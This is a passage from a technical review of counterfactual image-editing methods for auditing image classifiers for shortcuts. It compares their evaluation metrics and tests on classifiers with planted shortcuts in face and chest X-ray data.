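A single g-direction flipped 96.0% of age predictions and 97.5% of smile predictions on CelebA-HQ, compared with 89.9% and 97.1% for TIME. The edited faces were also more similar to the originals than TIME's, scoring 0.82 for age and 0.88 for smiles. However, the age edits changed an average of 4.51 facial attributes, about three times as many as ACE's.

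Sobieski and Biecek also trained a diffusion autoencoder on chest X-rays and tested an existing classifier on five labels. The flip rate was 91.4% for lung opacity, 91.1% for fluid around the lungs, 89.4% for support devices, 78.3% for partly collapsed lungs and 74.7% for lung lesions.

Some h-directions did as well or better. The best one for partly collapsed lungs flipped 99.2% of predictions, compared with 78.3% for the g-direction. For smiles, the three best flipped 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of 128 faces. These figures are somewhat inflated because Sobieski and Biecek picked the best directions by their flip rates.

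Another test by Sobieski and Biecek suggests that a high flip rate can be misleading. They used an autoencoder trained only on celebrity faces to edit ImageNet photographs, and the g-direction flipped 88% of predictions from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar". They take this as a sign that the method works even on unfamiliar images. But a generator trained on faces is unlikely to have learned what separates a banjo from a guitar, and Preechakul and colleagues warn that the codes of unfamiliar images may not be interpretable. Many of the flips could come from distortions that happen to change the classifier's score.

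The search over 128 step sizes also gives each image's prediction many chances to flip. An auditor should run the same search along random directions of the code. A g-direction that flips 96% of predictions is much less impressive if random directions flip 60% than if they flip 5%.

### One direction, several visible changes

Sobieski and Biecek repeated the age experiment with five source images. The five g-directions flipped 96.4% of predictions on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The choice of source image therefore hardly affected the flip rate, but it did affect how the edited images looked. Although all five directions changed the skin in some way, they changed the same person's eyes and chin differently.

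Even a single direction changed different faces in visibly different ways. One age direction altered a woman's skin and the area around her mouth, but in two men it mainly altered the upper lip. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that this may be because moustaches are more common in photographs of older men. The classifier might use moustaches, or the generator might add a hint of one to any man it makes older.

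The shift in the code is identical for every image, but the decoder combines it with the other numbers in the code, so its effect can differ from image to image. A flip rate of 96% therefore shows that one shift moves the classifier's score for nearly every image, but not that one cue is responsible. For the hospital, the same direction could remove pacemakers from the images of patients who have them and shrink the heart in everyone else's.

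To see what a direction does, Sobieski and Biecek averaged the pixel changes over many faces. Smile edits mostly changed the lips and teeth, while age edits changed the eyebrows, the mouth and one side of the chin. Such averages hide differences between groups, so the auditor should also compare how often predictions flip in each group. In a medical dataset, for example, the groups could be patients with and without a pacemaker.

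### Crediting pixels with the change in score

When Sobieski and Biecek removed a smile from one face, the edit also altered a hair clip, the eyes and the nose. They developed an attribution map that needs only the classifier's scores to separate the changes that mattered from the incidental ones.

The method moves along the direction until the classifier's probability for the original class is close to 0, and generates m images along the way. Each pixel i then receives the weight

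weight = (x_i − x′_i) / (m − 1) · Σ [f(x^{k+1}) − f(x^k)] / [x_i^{k+1} − x_i^k]

Here x is the original image, x′ is the last image on the path, and x^k is the k-th. The sum runs over the steps between consecutive images, and a step that leaves the pixel unchanged contributes zero.

Suppose three images have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, so nearly all of the drop happens in the last step. A pixel that darkens by 0.5 in the first step and then stays the same gets a weight of 0.25 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.05. A pixel that darkens by 0.5 only in the last step gets 0.25 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.4. The map therefore gives more weight to pixels that changed when the score did. In the smile example, it highlighted the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost no weight to the other changes.

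The formula is less helpful when pixels change together. The classifier gives one score per image, so the formula uses the whole change in score at each step for every pixel that changes. A pixel that darkens by 0.25 in each step gets 0.25 × (0.1/0.25 + 0.8/0.25) = 0.9, the entire fall in the score. Any other pixel that changes at a steady rate gets the same weight, wherever it is and however small its change. If a pacemaker and a patch of shoulder both fade steadily, they receive equal weights even if the shoulder doesn't affect the score.

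Sobieski and Biecek found that, on every dataset, their maps were more concentrated than plain pixel-difference maps, but a concentrated map can still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct test is to paste one change at a time into the original image and run the classifier again.

### Splitting the code into components

Disentangled diffusion autoencoders (DiDAE) are designed to change one property at a time. Bender and Morik introduced the method in January 2026, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) revised it in October. DiDAE takes its code from a large, frozen pretrained network such as CLIP and trains only the diffusion decoder.

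DiDAE then describes the code with a dictionary, a set of directions that each stand for one component. If the images have attribute labels, an alignment procedure finds perpendicular directions that match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, DiDAE can use the directions in which the codes vary most, but these may mix properties. On synthetic images of a square, they separated the square's brightness from the background's but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. A third option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns thousands of directions and describes each image with only a few of them.

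To explain a classifier, DiDAE fits a linear probe that predicts the classifier's score from the code z. Leaving out a constant, the probe's score is w · z, where w is a vector of weights, and the prediction flips when the score changes sign. The January version moved the code along a component v to the mirror-image score:

z′ = z − 2 · (w · z) / (w · v) · v

Suppose the code has one number for hair colour and one for gender, with w = (2, 1) and z = (1, 1). The score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, which means "blond". For the hair direction, v = (1, 0) and w · v = 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × 3/2 = 3 from the hair number. This gives z′ = (−2, 1), with a score of −4 + 1 = −3. The gender number stays the same, and DiDAE finds the edit without a search or gradient.

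The same formula works for gender. With v = (0, 1) it gives z′ = (1, −5), which again scores −3, but the gender number moves by 6 instead of 3. If the gender weight were 0.01, the number would have to move by about 400, far beyond anything in real images. The formula can therefore flip the probe's prediction by changing any component with a nonzero weight, however small.

Bender and colleagues replaced this step in October. DiDAE now moves a component only to the lowest or highest value seen in a set of real images, and uses the formula just to check whether this reaches the boundary. If the hair colour and gender values both range from −1 to 2 in real images, moving hair colour to −1 gives a score of −1 and flips the prediction, while moving gender to −1 gives a score of 1 and leaves the prediction as "blond". The limit makes comparing components meaningful, although a combination of ordinary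 values can still produce an unusual image.

### Tests with known shortcuts

Bender and colleagues tested the October version on three classifiers with planted shortcuts. The table gives non-adversarial flip rates as a percentage of all images. "Single direction" is a diffusion autoencoder that moves every code straight across the boundary by a fixed amount.

| Classifier | Single direction | SCE | DiDAE |
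|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, linked to the background | 0.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 |
| Blond hair, linked to gender | 53.6 | 96.5 | 58.9 |
| Tumour tissue, linked to hospital | 41.8 | 43.0 | 58.3 |

The January version of DiDAE reached 17.5% on the square and 42.0% on blond hair. Not all of the improvement comes from the method, since SCE's rate on the square also rose between the two sets of experiments, from 36.0% to 92.1%.

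DiDAE's flip rate on blond hair is low partly because its edits are cleaner. The classifier relied about equally on hair colour and gender. When an edit changes only the hair, the gender cue still favours the original class, and Bender and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. A method that changes both cues flips more predictions, but the auditor cannot separate their effects. An edit that does not flip the prediction can still be informative if the auditor records how far the score moved.

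The single-direction method moves along w, which is (2, 1) in the worked example, so it changes hair and gender together. Bender and colleagues use it to represent all methods with one direction per classifier, including Sobieski and Biecek's Global Counterfactual Directions. This is a little unfair to Sobieski and Biecek, who search for a suitable step size for each image and have h-directions as alternatives.

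DiDAE's clearest advantage is speed. It made 47.8 edits per second on the square and 14.3 on blond hair, compared with 0.02 for SCE. On tissue images, it made only 0.35 per second.

Bender and colleagues also used the edits to repair the classifiers. They kept the edits that changed only the shortcut, gave them the original images' labels and trained the classifiers further on them. On real, balanced test images, this closed 77.0% of the gap to perfect accuracy for the square, 35.5% for blond hair and 35.0% for tumours. SCE's edits closed 90.6%, 23.4% and 22.2%, with the last two figures each from a single run. Adversarial edits would be unlikely to improve accuracy on real images, so these gains are good evidence that many of the edits contained the shortcut.

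For the square and blond hair, however, the experimenters had built the dictionary from labels that included the shortcut. These tests show that DiDAE can edit a known shortcut separately, but they don't show that it can discover an unknown one.

### Searching a dictionary for unknown shortcuts

In a further experiment, DiDAE searches for directions that flip predictions in a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, which other researchers had learned from CLIP's codes. For each promising direction, DiDAE predicts from the probe which images should flip. It then generates those edits, queries the real classifier, and encodes each edited image again to confirm that the intended component moved. The ranking counts only flips that pass every check.

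Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut in a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats by keeping only training images in which fireboats had a water jet and lifeboats did not. The water-jet direction ranked first, with 444 flips predicted by the probe. The real classifier changed its prediction in 109 cases, and 92 of those passed the last check. A direction labelled "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, 309, but only 4 passed the last check.

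Recovering the water jet was easier than finding a natural shortcut, because the experimenters had used the same dictionary direction to select the training images. After retraining, average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on real images without a jet and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one, which is separate evidence that the classifier had relied on the jet.

The method was also tested on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, trained without a planted shortcut. In the ranking, directions for rail tracks and graffiti came after one that changed the car's body. Graffiti was already a known shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. The track edits often turned the whole scene into a view down the rails, sometimes with no car left. A flipped prediction on an image without a car shows how the classifier treats an empty track, but doesn't establish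 that adding rails beside an unchanged car would also flip the prediction.

The dictionary's automatic names were unreliable too. The direction named "bin" changed the car's body, so an auditor has to look at the edited pairs to learn what a direction does.

### When the probe is wrong about the classifier

Only about a quarter of the flips the probe predicted for the water jet occurred in the real classifier. Some of the missing flips are due to the decoder, which may fail to draw the requested change. A linear probe can also match the classifier's predictions while using different cues, as can SCE's smoothed copy of the classifier.

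Suppose a patient's code has one number for heart size and one for a pacemaker, and the two are always equal in the hospital's data. A classifier whose score is 2 × heart then makes the same predictions on this data as a probe whose score is heart + pacemaker. For a patient with the code (1, 1), both scores are 2. The January formula would flip the probe's prediction by changing the pacemaker number to −3, which makes the probe's score 1 − 3 = −2. The classifier's score stays at 2 because the heart number hasn't changed, so querying the real classifier exposes the error.

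The opposite error, missing a shortcut the classifier does use, is harder to catch. To search a large dictionary, DiDAE fits a probe that gives most directions zero weight, and it tests only the rest. If the classifier uses pacemakers but the probe puts all the weight on heart size, DiDAE never makes a pacemaker edit, and the later checks cannot recover the shortcut. An auditor could reduce this risk by fitting the probe to the classifier's scores on generated variations, as Sobieski and Biecek do with their proxy, because heart size and pacemakers may vary separately in those images.

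## Measuring closeness, realism and changed predictions

Querying the real classifier shows whether an edit changed its prediction. Papers on target-class edits most often report the flip rate, which is the share of edits that did, and usually add scores for closeness and realism. Each score measures one narrow property, and a method can do well on several of them without revealing which cues the classifier uses.

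### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of edits that the audited classifier assigns to the target class. It can reach 100% with adversarial examples, and it also depends on the choice of target. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) used DVCE to flip 90% of a Swin Transformer's predictions when the target resembled the original class, such as cheetah to leopard. With ten other targets per class, many of them unrelated, the rate was 55%.

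A low flip rate distorts closeness and realism scores, because researchers usually compute them on successful edits only. A method that succeeds on just the easiest photographs, which need the smallest changes, will seem to stay very close to the originals. Jeanneret and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared DiME with DiVE, a method built on an older type of generator. DiVE's published results omitted the flip rate, so the team recomputed its edits and found that it had flipped only 44.6% of smile predictions.

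They then ran DiVE for longer, which raised its flip rate to 92.0%, but the share of edited faces that a face-recognition network matched to the originals fell from 97.3% to 73.4%. For DiME, the share was 98.3%, so the two methods had looked about equally good at preserving identity until their flip rates were comparable.

DiME had a similar problem on another dataset, CelebA-HQ. Its default settings flipped only 41% of predictions, and Jeanneret and colleagues had to strengthen the guidance to reach 97%.

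Published flip rates for the same method can differ. ACE has two versions, one that penalises absolute pixel differences and one that penalises squared differences. Its paper reports a flip rate of at least 95% for both versions, but Weng and colleagues measured 84.3% for smiles and 77.5% for age with the squared version on CelebA. Sobieski and Biecek list 96.1% for smiles and 95.6% for age with the same version and dataset. An auditor choosing a method should therefore measure its flip rate on the classifier being audited.

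### Change in confidence and COUT

A flip from 51% to 49% counts as much as one from 99% to 1%. Two scores record the size of the change. The mean absolute difference averages the absolute change in the target probability, much as LANCE does for the original label. The other score is

BKL = average of 1 − p(c | x′)

where p(c | x′) is the target probability of the edited image. BKL is short for "bounded KL", after the statistical distance it is based on, and lower values are better. If an edit raises the target probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the absolute difference is 0.7 and BKL is 0.2.

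On CelebA smiles, ACE and FastDiME flipped almost the same share of predictions (97.6% and 99.0%), but their average target probabilities were about 80% and 90%. A higher target probability isn't necessarily better for an audit, since pushing a prediction far past the decision boundary may require changes that the flip didn't need. Adversarial examples can also score very well on both flip rate and target probability.

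COUT (counterfactual transition) measures how much of the edit the classifier needs before it changes its prediction. A program copies the edited pixels into the original, starting with those that changed most, and records the classifier's probabilities along the way. Then

COUT = average probability of the target class − average probability of the original class

with both averages taken over the whole path. COUT runs from −1 to 1.

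Suppose a classifier has only two classes and an edit raises the target probability from 0.1 to 0.9. If the probability reaches 0.8 when half of the pixels are in place, the average along the path is 0.65 for the target and 0.35 for the original class, so COUT is 0.30. If it reaches only 0.2 at the halfway point, the averages swap and COUT is −0.30. Both edits flip the prediction with the same final confidence, but in the first, the largest pixel changes produce most of the increase in target probability.

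On CelebA smiles, ACE had a COUT score of 0.78 and FastDiME 0.45. Weng and colleagues attribute the gap to ACE needing only to cross the decision boundary, while FastDiME maximises the target probability. That can't be the whole reason, because a lower final target probability reduces COUT if all else is equal. ACE probably concentrates its effective changes in fewer pixels.

A strong adversarial pattern in a few pixels would also have a high COUT. A change in brightness across the whole image would have a low one, even if the classifier relied on brightness, because no small group of pixels accounts for the effect. Rankings also vary between datasets. For smiles, DiME had a higher COUT than ACE on the higher-resolution CelebA-HQ (0.65 against 0.55) but a lower one on CelebA (0.53 against 0.78).

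### Closeness in pixels and in features

The simplest measures of closeness compare the images pixel by pixel:

L1 = Σ | x_i − x′_i |

L2 = √ Σ (x_i − x′_i)²

Suppose one edit of a 224 by 224 X-ray changes every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice, and another removes a pacemaker by changing 1,500 pixels by 0.8. The invisible edit has an L1 distance of 502 and an L2 distance of 2.2, while removing the pacemaker gives 1,200 and 31. Both measures rate the invisible edit as closer to the original, although it gives the auditor no information. The gap is much larger under L2 because squaring penalises large changes more heavily. This is consistent with what Jeanneret and colleagues saw in ACE, where edits were sparser with the absolute (L1) penalty and broader with the squared (L2) penalty.

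LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by their features in a pretrained network instead of by their pixels. It adds up the squared differences between these features at several layers, so identical images score 0. The weights in this sum were fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike.

Väth and colleagues prefer LPIPS to pixel distances because it is closer to human perception, but their results show that it can be misleading when used alone. Like every closeness score, it gives better scores to edits that change very little. One of the classifiers they tested with DVCE was an untrained network with random weights. Its edits had the lowest LPIPS of all, 0.26, but none of them reached the target class.

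Researchers also use LPIPS to measure diversity, by averaging it over pairs of different edits of the same photograph. A higher average means more varied edits. DiME scored 0.213, ACE 0.110 and DiVE 0.044, but Jeanneret and colleagues point out that some of DiME's variety comes from the background and other regions that should not have changed.

For faces, a recognition network turns the original and edited images into vectors, and the cosine between them measures how alike the faces are. Face verification accuracy is the share of edits whose cosine is above 0.5, while face similarity is the average cosine, without a threshold. The threshold hides large differences. On CelebA smiles, DiME and ACE had verification accuracies of 98.3% and 99.9%, but face similarities of 0.73 and 0.87.

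A face recognition network has to identify the same person in different photographs, so it learns to ignore backgrounds, lighting and clothes. An edit could replace the whole background and still score high on face similarity, which is a serious gap in the measure if the suspected shortcut is in the background.

SimSiam similarity, written S³, extends the idea to other kinds of images. SimSiam is a network that learned, without labels, to give similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph, so S³ may undercount changes in colour. S³ also varies over a narrower range than face similarity. Two unrelated CelebA-HQ faces have an S³ of 0.43 and a face similarity of 0.26. For age edits, ACE and DiME scored 0.774 and 0.660 in face similarity, but 0.942 and 0.938 in S³. Jeanneret and colleagues present the two measures as equivalent because both ranked the methods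 in the same order, but the comparison covered only three methods and a random baseline.

### FID and its split version

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images. The Inception network, an older image classifier, turns each image into a list of features. A program then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ‖ μ₁ − μ₂ ‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2 (Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

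With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the originals have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the edits have 3.2 and 1.1, the FID is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Lower values are better.

FID was designed for newly generated images, which have no counterparts in the real set. An edited photograph shares most of its pixels with its original, so the two have nearly the same features whether or not the changed part looks real. A method that leaves every image unchanged gets a perfect FID of 0. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses the split version of FID for this reason, though it reports most of the other scores described so far.

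Jeanneret and colleagues introduced the split version, sFID. They divide the photographs into two halves, edit one half, and compare the edits with the unedited photographs in the other, so that no edit is compared with its own original. They repeat this ten times and average the results.

Switching from FID to sFID affected the conclusions. ACE's attack produces images with visible artefacts, which a denoising step can remove. The uncleaned images scored better than a cleaned version on FID (1.87 against 2.64), but the two were nearly equal on sFID (4.63 and 4.61).

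sFID has a drawback of its own. Two random halves of a set of real photographs never match exactly, and FID overestimates the distance between small sets. Even a method that changed nothing would therefore have an sFID well above 0. The results for CelebA-HQ smiles show how much this matters.

| Method | FID | sFID | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.2 | 20.2 | 17.0 |
| TIME | 11.0 | 23.8 | 12.8 |
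| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 9.6 |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.6 |

ACE's sFID of 20.2 and the global directions' 7.9 are not directly comparable, because Sobieski and Biecek calculated theirs differently. They split the data into four parts and compared each part's edits with the originals in the other three. The gap therefore doesn't establish that ACE's good FID came from untouched pixels or that the global directions are far more realistic. ACE's low FID suggests that its edits, as a set, barely differ from real photographs, so most of its 20.2 is probably the distance between two halves of the data before any editing. If so, no method could have scored 7.9 with ACE's images and procedure. Publishing the sFID of unedited photographs beside each result would settle the question.

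Augustin and colleagues use a different remedy when evaluating DVCE. They divide the ImageNet classes into two groups, A and B, edit photographs from A towards similar classes in B and vice versa, and compare the edits with real photographs of the target group. Unedited photographs score 41.5, so a method that changes nothing now scores badly. DVCE scored 17.6 and Blended Diffusion 27.9. SVCE, which changes pixels directly and works only with robust classifiers, scored 25.6, although its edits were the closest to the originals in both pixel distance and LPIPS.

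This version shows whether the edits resemble the target classes, but a generator could improve its score by adding typical features that the classifier ignores. FID also describes a whole set, so a few nonsensical edits can go unnoticed among many good ones. The values depend on which Inception features the program uses. Väth and colleagues used 64 features instead of the usual 2,048, so their FIDs of about 1 to 3 can't be compared with those above.

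### Changed attributes and Correlation Difference

Papers also treat a lower number of changed facial attributes as better. The separate network that detects the attributes is known as the oracle.

Jeanneret and colleagues object that penalizing edits for changing more attributes conflicts with the purpose of an audit. If a smile classifier also relies on high cheekbones, an accurate edit should change the cheekbones too. A method that reveals this shortcut then scores worse than one that edits only the mouth.

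They propose Correlation Difference instead. For each edited image, let δ_a be the change in attribute a according to the oracle: +1 if the attribute appeared, −1 if it disappeared and 0 if it stayed the same. Let q be the attribute that the edit targets. Then

CD = Σ_a | c_qa − c′_qa |

where c_qa is the correlation between the labels q and a in the dataset, and c′_qa is the correlation between δ_q and δ_a over all successful edits. A lower value is better.

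Suppose an auditor edits four X-rays, removing heart disease from two and adding it to two, so the changes in heart disease are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The pacemaker changes are −1, 0, +1 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.71. If the correlation in the hospital's data is 0.60, the pacemaker adds 0.11 to CD. If a method never changes the pacemaker, the correlation is strictly undefined, but treating it as 0 adds 0.60 to CD, even though the method changes fewer attributes.

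On CelebA smiles, DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average and the longer run of DiVE changed 4.63, but their CDs were close, at 2.30 and 2.36. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that counting attributes had exaggerated DiME's advantage. On CelebA-HQ smiles, ACE changed fewer attributes than DiME but had a worse CD (2.61 against 1.82), so the two scores rank the methods in opposite orders.

However, the formula for CD doesn't use the audited classifier. It compares the edits with correlations in the dataset, and a classifier need not use all of them. If the hospital's classifier ignores pacemakers, a faithful edit leaves them in place and gets a worse CD score. ACE's results suggest that a generator can improve CD by itself. Passing the attack's output through the diffusion model lowered CD from 3.05 to 1.68, while the number of changed attributes stayed almost the same. Jeanneret and colleagues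 take this as evidence that the diffusion model has captured how attributes depend on each other, which is information about the generator's training data.

Both scores are also valid only if the oracle detects each attribute separately. It learned from the same faces, in which many attributes occur together, so it may partly infer high cheekbones from a smile. Its cheekbone prediction could then change when only the mouth had changed.

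### What people see in the edits

Augustin and colleagues asked 20 machine-learning researchers to rate 44 edits and reported the results as percentages. The participants saw each original with the results of three methods in random order, and picked all the images that had meaningful features of the target class, looked realistic, or showed subtle but understandable changes.

| Method | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
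|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 62.0 | 34.7 | 45.0 |
| SVCE | 48.4 | 24.6 | 50.6 |
| Blended Diffusion | 38.7 | 52.2 | 31.0 |

Participants rated Blended Diffusion the most realistic, although it had the worst FID. Some of its edits had failed and left the photograph almost unchanged. For one such edit, from siamang (a species of gibbon) to gorilla, 80% of participants judged the image realistic but only 20% judged it meaningful. An edit can therefore score well on realism, as on ordinary FID, because it barely changes the photograph.

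DVCE's 34.7% is still low for a method meant to produce natural-looking images. An auditor also needs to know how many of its edits were both meaningful and realistic, which can't be worked out from the separate percentages. The study used a robust classifier, so it doesn't show how people would rate DVCE's edits for an ordinary classifier, where a helper's gradient is involved. For attribute edits, people instead have to judge whether the original label still holds, as LANCE's raters did.

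### A second opinion from other classifiers

Väth and colleagues argue that small user studies and hand-picked examples are a poor basis for comparing methods. They generated 92,400 edits with DVCE and variants of it, for six trained classifiers and the untrained one, and recommend reporting four scores: flip rate, LPIPS, FID and oracle target accuracy. The last is

oracle target accuracy = edits that another classifier assigns to the target class / all edits

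The oracles here are several ordinary classifiers trained on the same classes. DVCE flipped 95% of a ConvNeXt's predictions, but the oracles assigned only 28% to 54% of those edits to the target class. For the one robust classifier, DVCE flipped 84% of predictions, and the oracles assigned 66% to 76% of those edits to the target class.

Väth and colleagues take the low agreement to mean that many of the edits are adversarial. They also suggest that the classifiers rely on features that don't define the class. These are very different conclusions for an audit, and oracle target accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. If removing a pacemaker flips the hospital classifier's prediction, a second classifier that doesn't rely on pacemakers will still predict heart disease, and the edit counts as a failure even though it has revealed the shortcut. SCE's measure of adversarial flips is less affected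 by this problem because it uses a retrained copy of the audited classifier, which is likely to have learned the same shortcut.

The untrained network's gradient contained no information about any class, yet the oracles assigned 14% to 23% of its edits to the target class. This fell to about zero when DVCE's robust helper was removed, so the helper had drawn recognisable target features without any contribution from the audited classifier. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding edits that the audited classifier does not assign to the target class. That would have removed all of these edits from the untrained network, but it would not remove features that the helper adds to successful edits.

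### Scores that depend on the audited classifier

In 2025, Bender and colleagues criticised earlier evaluations for concentrating on small changes and image quality without deriving their scores from a definition of a good explanation. Their October 2026 paper on DiDAE leaves out FID, LPIPS, face similarity and pixel distances. They argue that FID scores a set of images, whereas a user sees one explanation, and that closeness scores favour many small changes over one clear change.

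They instead measure how far each edit moves two named factors, such as blondness and maleness for a hair-colour classifier, or tumour likelihood and staining strength for tissue images. An edit should move one factor clearly. They also ask for several different edits of each photograph, so one edit can show the hair and another the gender cue, which eases the conflict between sparsity and honesty. But the experimenters must know both factors in advance, and the measurement is exact only for their synthetic squares, where a program can read the brightness directly from the image.

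An auditor can test which scores bear on classifier fidelity by keeping a set of edited X-rays fixed and replacing the audited classifier with another. The pixel distances, LPIPS, face similarity, S³, FID and sFID, which measure image quality and closeness, stay the same because they depend only on the images. The number of changed attributes and CD also stay the same, although they describe the content of the edits. Any of these scores can change if the auditor counts only successful edits, but only because the new classifier changes which edits are counted.

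Flip rate, change in confidence and COUT depend on the classifier, so they bear on fidelity. They are not enough to establish it, because an edit that both shrinks the heart and removes the pacemaker can flip classifiers that use either cue. Controls such as a retrained copy or an untrained network can rule out some false explanations but can't confirm the right one. To confirm it, experimenters need to know which cue the classifier uses. They can, for example, plant a shortcut and check whether confidence changes more in classifiers that depend more on the shortcut.

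## Tests on classifiers with planted shortcuts

Experimenters need classifiers with known shortcuts to test whether an audit is correct. They choose or alter the training images so that a cue such as a pacemaker accompanies the label, train a classifier on them, and run the audit. A good audit should detect the planted cue, measure a larger effect when the classifier depends more on the cue, and measure very little effect when the classifier does not use it.

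A classifier does not always learn a planted cue. When Jabbour and colleagues linked pacemakers perfectly to heart failure, their classifier did not visibly depend on them. Experimenters therefore also test the classifier on real images in which the cue and the label are unrelated. If its accuracy drops sharply on these images, it probably learned the shortcut.

### Smiling men and unsmiling women

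An older test used celebrity photographs in which one attribute completely determined another. For example, all the men smiled and none of the women did. The experimenters trained a classifier on these photographs, made edits toward the target class, and checked whether the edits changed both the smile and the apparent gender.

Jeanneret and colleagues object that this setup is too extreme because it links only two attributes and correlates them perfectly. In the real dataset, many attributes are correlated with smiling to different degrees, and a method that exposes a perfect correlation could still miss a partial one. They proposed Correlation Difference to account for these partial correlations.

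When smiling and gender are perfectly correlated in the training images, they predict the label equally well, so the classifier may have learned either or both. If an edit changes only the mouth, the method may have missed the gender cue, or the classifier may never have used it.

### Removing and adding four suspected shortcuts

Weng and colleagues varied the strength of the link between shortcut and label. For each of four tasks they built three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases carried the shortcut. At 50% the shortcut gave no information about the label. The tasks were to recognise an enlarged heart (with pacemakers as the shortcut), a collapsed lung (chest drains), a malignant skin lesion (ruler markings) and a person's age (smiles).

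The four classifiers trained at 100% learned to rely on the shortcuts. Each had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same link, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on balanced ones. For the classifiers trained at 50%, the two AUROCs differed by at most 0.02.

For the audit, FastDiME removed the shortcut from balanced test images that had it and added it to those that did not, guided by a second classifier trained to recognise the shortcut. The audited classifier only scored the images before and after editing. Weng and colleagues averaged the absolute change in its confidence in the positive label, and also the signed change (original minus edited confidence), which is positive when the edit lowered the confidence. Each cell below gives the results for the classifiers trained at 100%, 75% and 50%, in that order.

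| Shortcut | Absolute change | Signed change, shortcut removed | Signed change, shortcut added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.36 / 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.14 / −0.01 | −0.26 / −0.03 / −0.02 |
| Chest drain | 0.13 / 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.01 / −0.01 | −0.22 / −0.10 / −0.02 |
| Ruler markings | 0.19 / 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.01 / −0.04 | −0.20 / −0.09 / −0.03 |
| Smile | 0.32 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.18 / 0.09 | −0.27 / −0.04 / 0.04 |

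The absolute change rose with the strength of the link in all four tasks. But it was 0.12 even for the balanced pacemaker classifier, which was trained on data where pacemakers did not predict the label. That classifier's signed changes averaged close to zero, so its confidence rose on some images and fell by about as much on others. Most of the 0.12 is therefore probably a side effect of editing, such as redrawn texture or a slightly altered heart. It is only a rough floor for other classifiers, which may respond differently to the same side effects.

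The floor matters most for partial links. With a 75% link, the absolute change for pacemakers was 0.15, hardly above the floor of 0.12. The signed change when pacemakers are removed gives a much clearer contrast, 0.14 against −0.01.

Signed changes can also separate the shortcut's effect from a side effect of editing that always shifts the confidence in the same direction. Suppose the shortcut raises the confidence by E, and the side effect lowers it by S in every edit. Removing the shortcut then lowers the confidence by E + S, and adding it lowers the confidence by S − E, so half the difference between these drops is E. For pacemakers, E is 0.33, 0.085 and 0.005, and for smiles it is 0.315, 0.11 and 0.025. The values for the balanced classifiers are now near zero, as they should be. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that edits remove and add the shortcut equally well.

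Chest drains show that this assumption can fail badly. Removing them lowered the most biased classifier's confidence by only 0.04, while adding them raised it by 0.22. An auditor who had only removed drains might have concluded that the classifier barely used them, although its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on balanced images. The removal effect was probably small because the edits were incomplete. In a separate test on images that all contained the shortcut, removal changed the confidence of the drain classifier that guided the edits by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers, so many of the drains were apparently still recognisable. Unless an edit has removed the cue, a small effect isn't evidence that the classifier ignores it, and the figures for different shortcuts aren't directly comparable.

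Conversely, an edit that removes a pacemaker could also make the heart look healthier. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the medical shortcut classifiers only on images of ill patients, so that signs of illness could not help them recognise the shortcut. The edits seem to have preserved most of the evidence of disease, since flipping the shortcut in every test image changed the AUROC of the balanced classifiers by at most 0.04.

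Weng and colleagues had to name the pacemaker in advance and collect labelled examples to train the guiding classifier. Their experiment is good evidence that edits can measure reliance on a suspected shortcut, but it does not test whether the edits would lead an auditor to suspect pacemakers.

### A link between camera view and disease

In September 2026, Xing and colleagues ran a similar test with a cue that affects the whole image. Chest X-rays can pass through a patient from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with the patient lying down. The researchers planted a link between this direction and fluid around the lungs, at ten strengths. At the weakest, 18% of the back-to-front images and 10% of the front-to-back images showed fluid. At the strongest, the figures were 81% and 0.6%.

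Their generator, RadCF, then changed the view of each test image, and they measured reliance on the view as the share of images whose fluid prediction changed. This share rose from 0.11 when the link was weakest to 0.47 when it was strongest. The classifiers' AUROC on real images ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, and an auditor who had only one classifier would not have suspected a shortcut from its score.

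As a control, Xing and colleagues flipped, shifted and recoloured the originals slightly. The change rate for these images did not rise as the planted link got stronger, so the biased classifiers weren't just more sensitive to any alteration. But the control images did not pass through the generator, so they don't show how much of the 0.11 comes from regenerating the image and how much from the weak link that remained.

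View edits may also alter the disease. In a separate evaluation of RadCF, another classifier's prediction for fluid matched the original in 73% of view edits, compared with 83% of age edits. Some of the gap may come from that classifier's own errors. Altered fluid could explain part of the change rate at every strength of the planted link, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate rises as the link gets stronger.

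Xing and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut by adding copies of the training images with a different view but the same disease label. They compared this method with two ordinary remedies. The table shows the change rate at three strengths of the link.

| Training images | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set only | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 |
| Rare combinations of view and disease repeated | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 |
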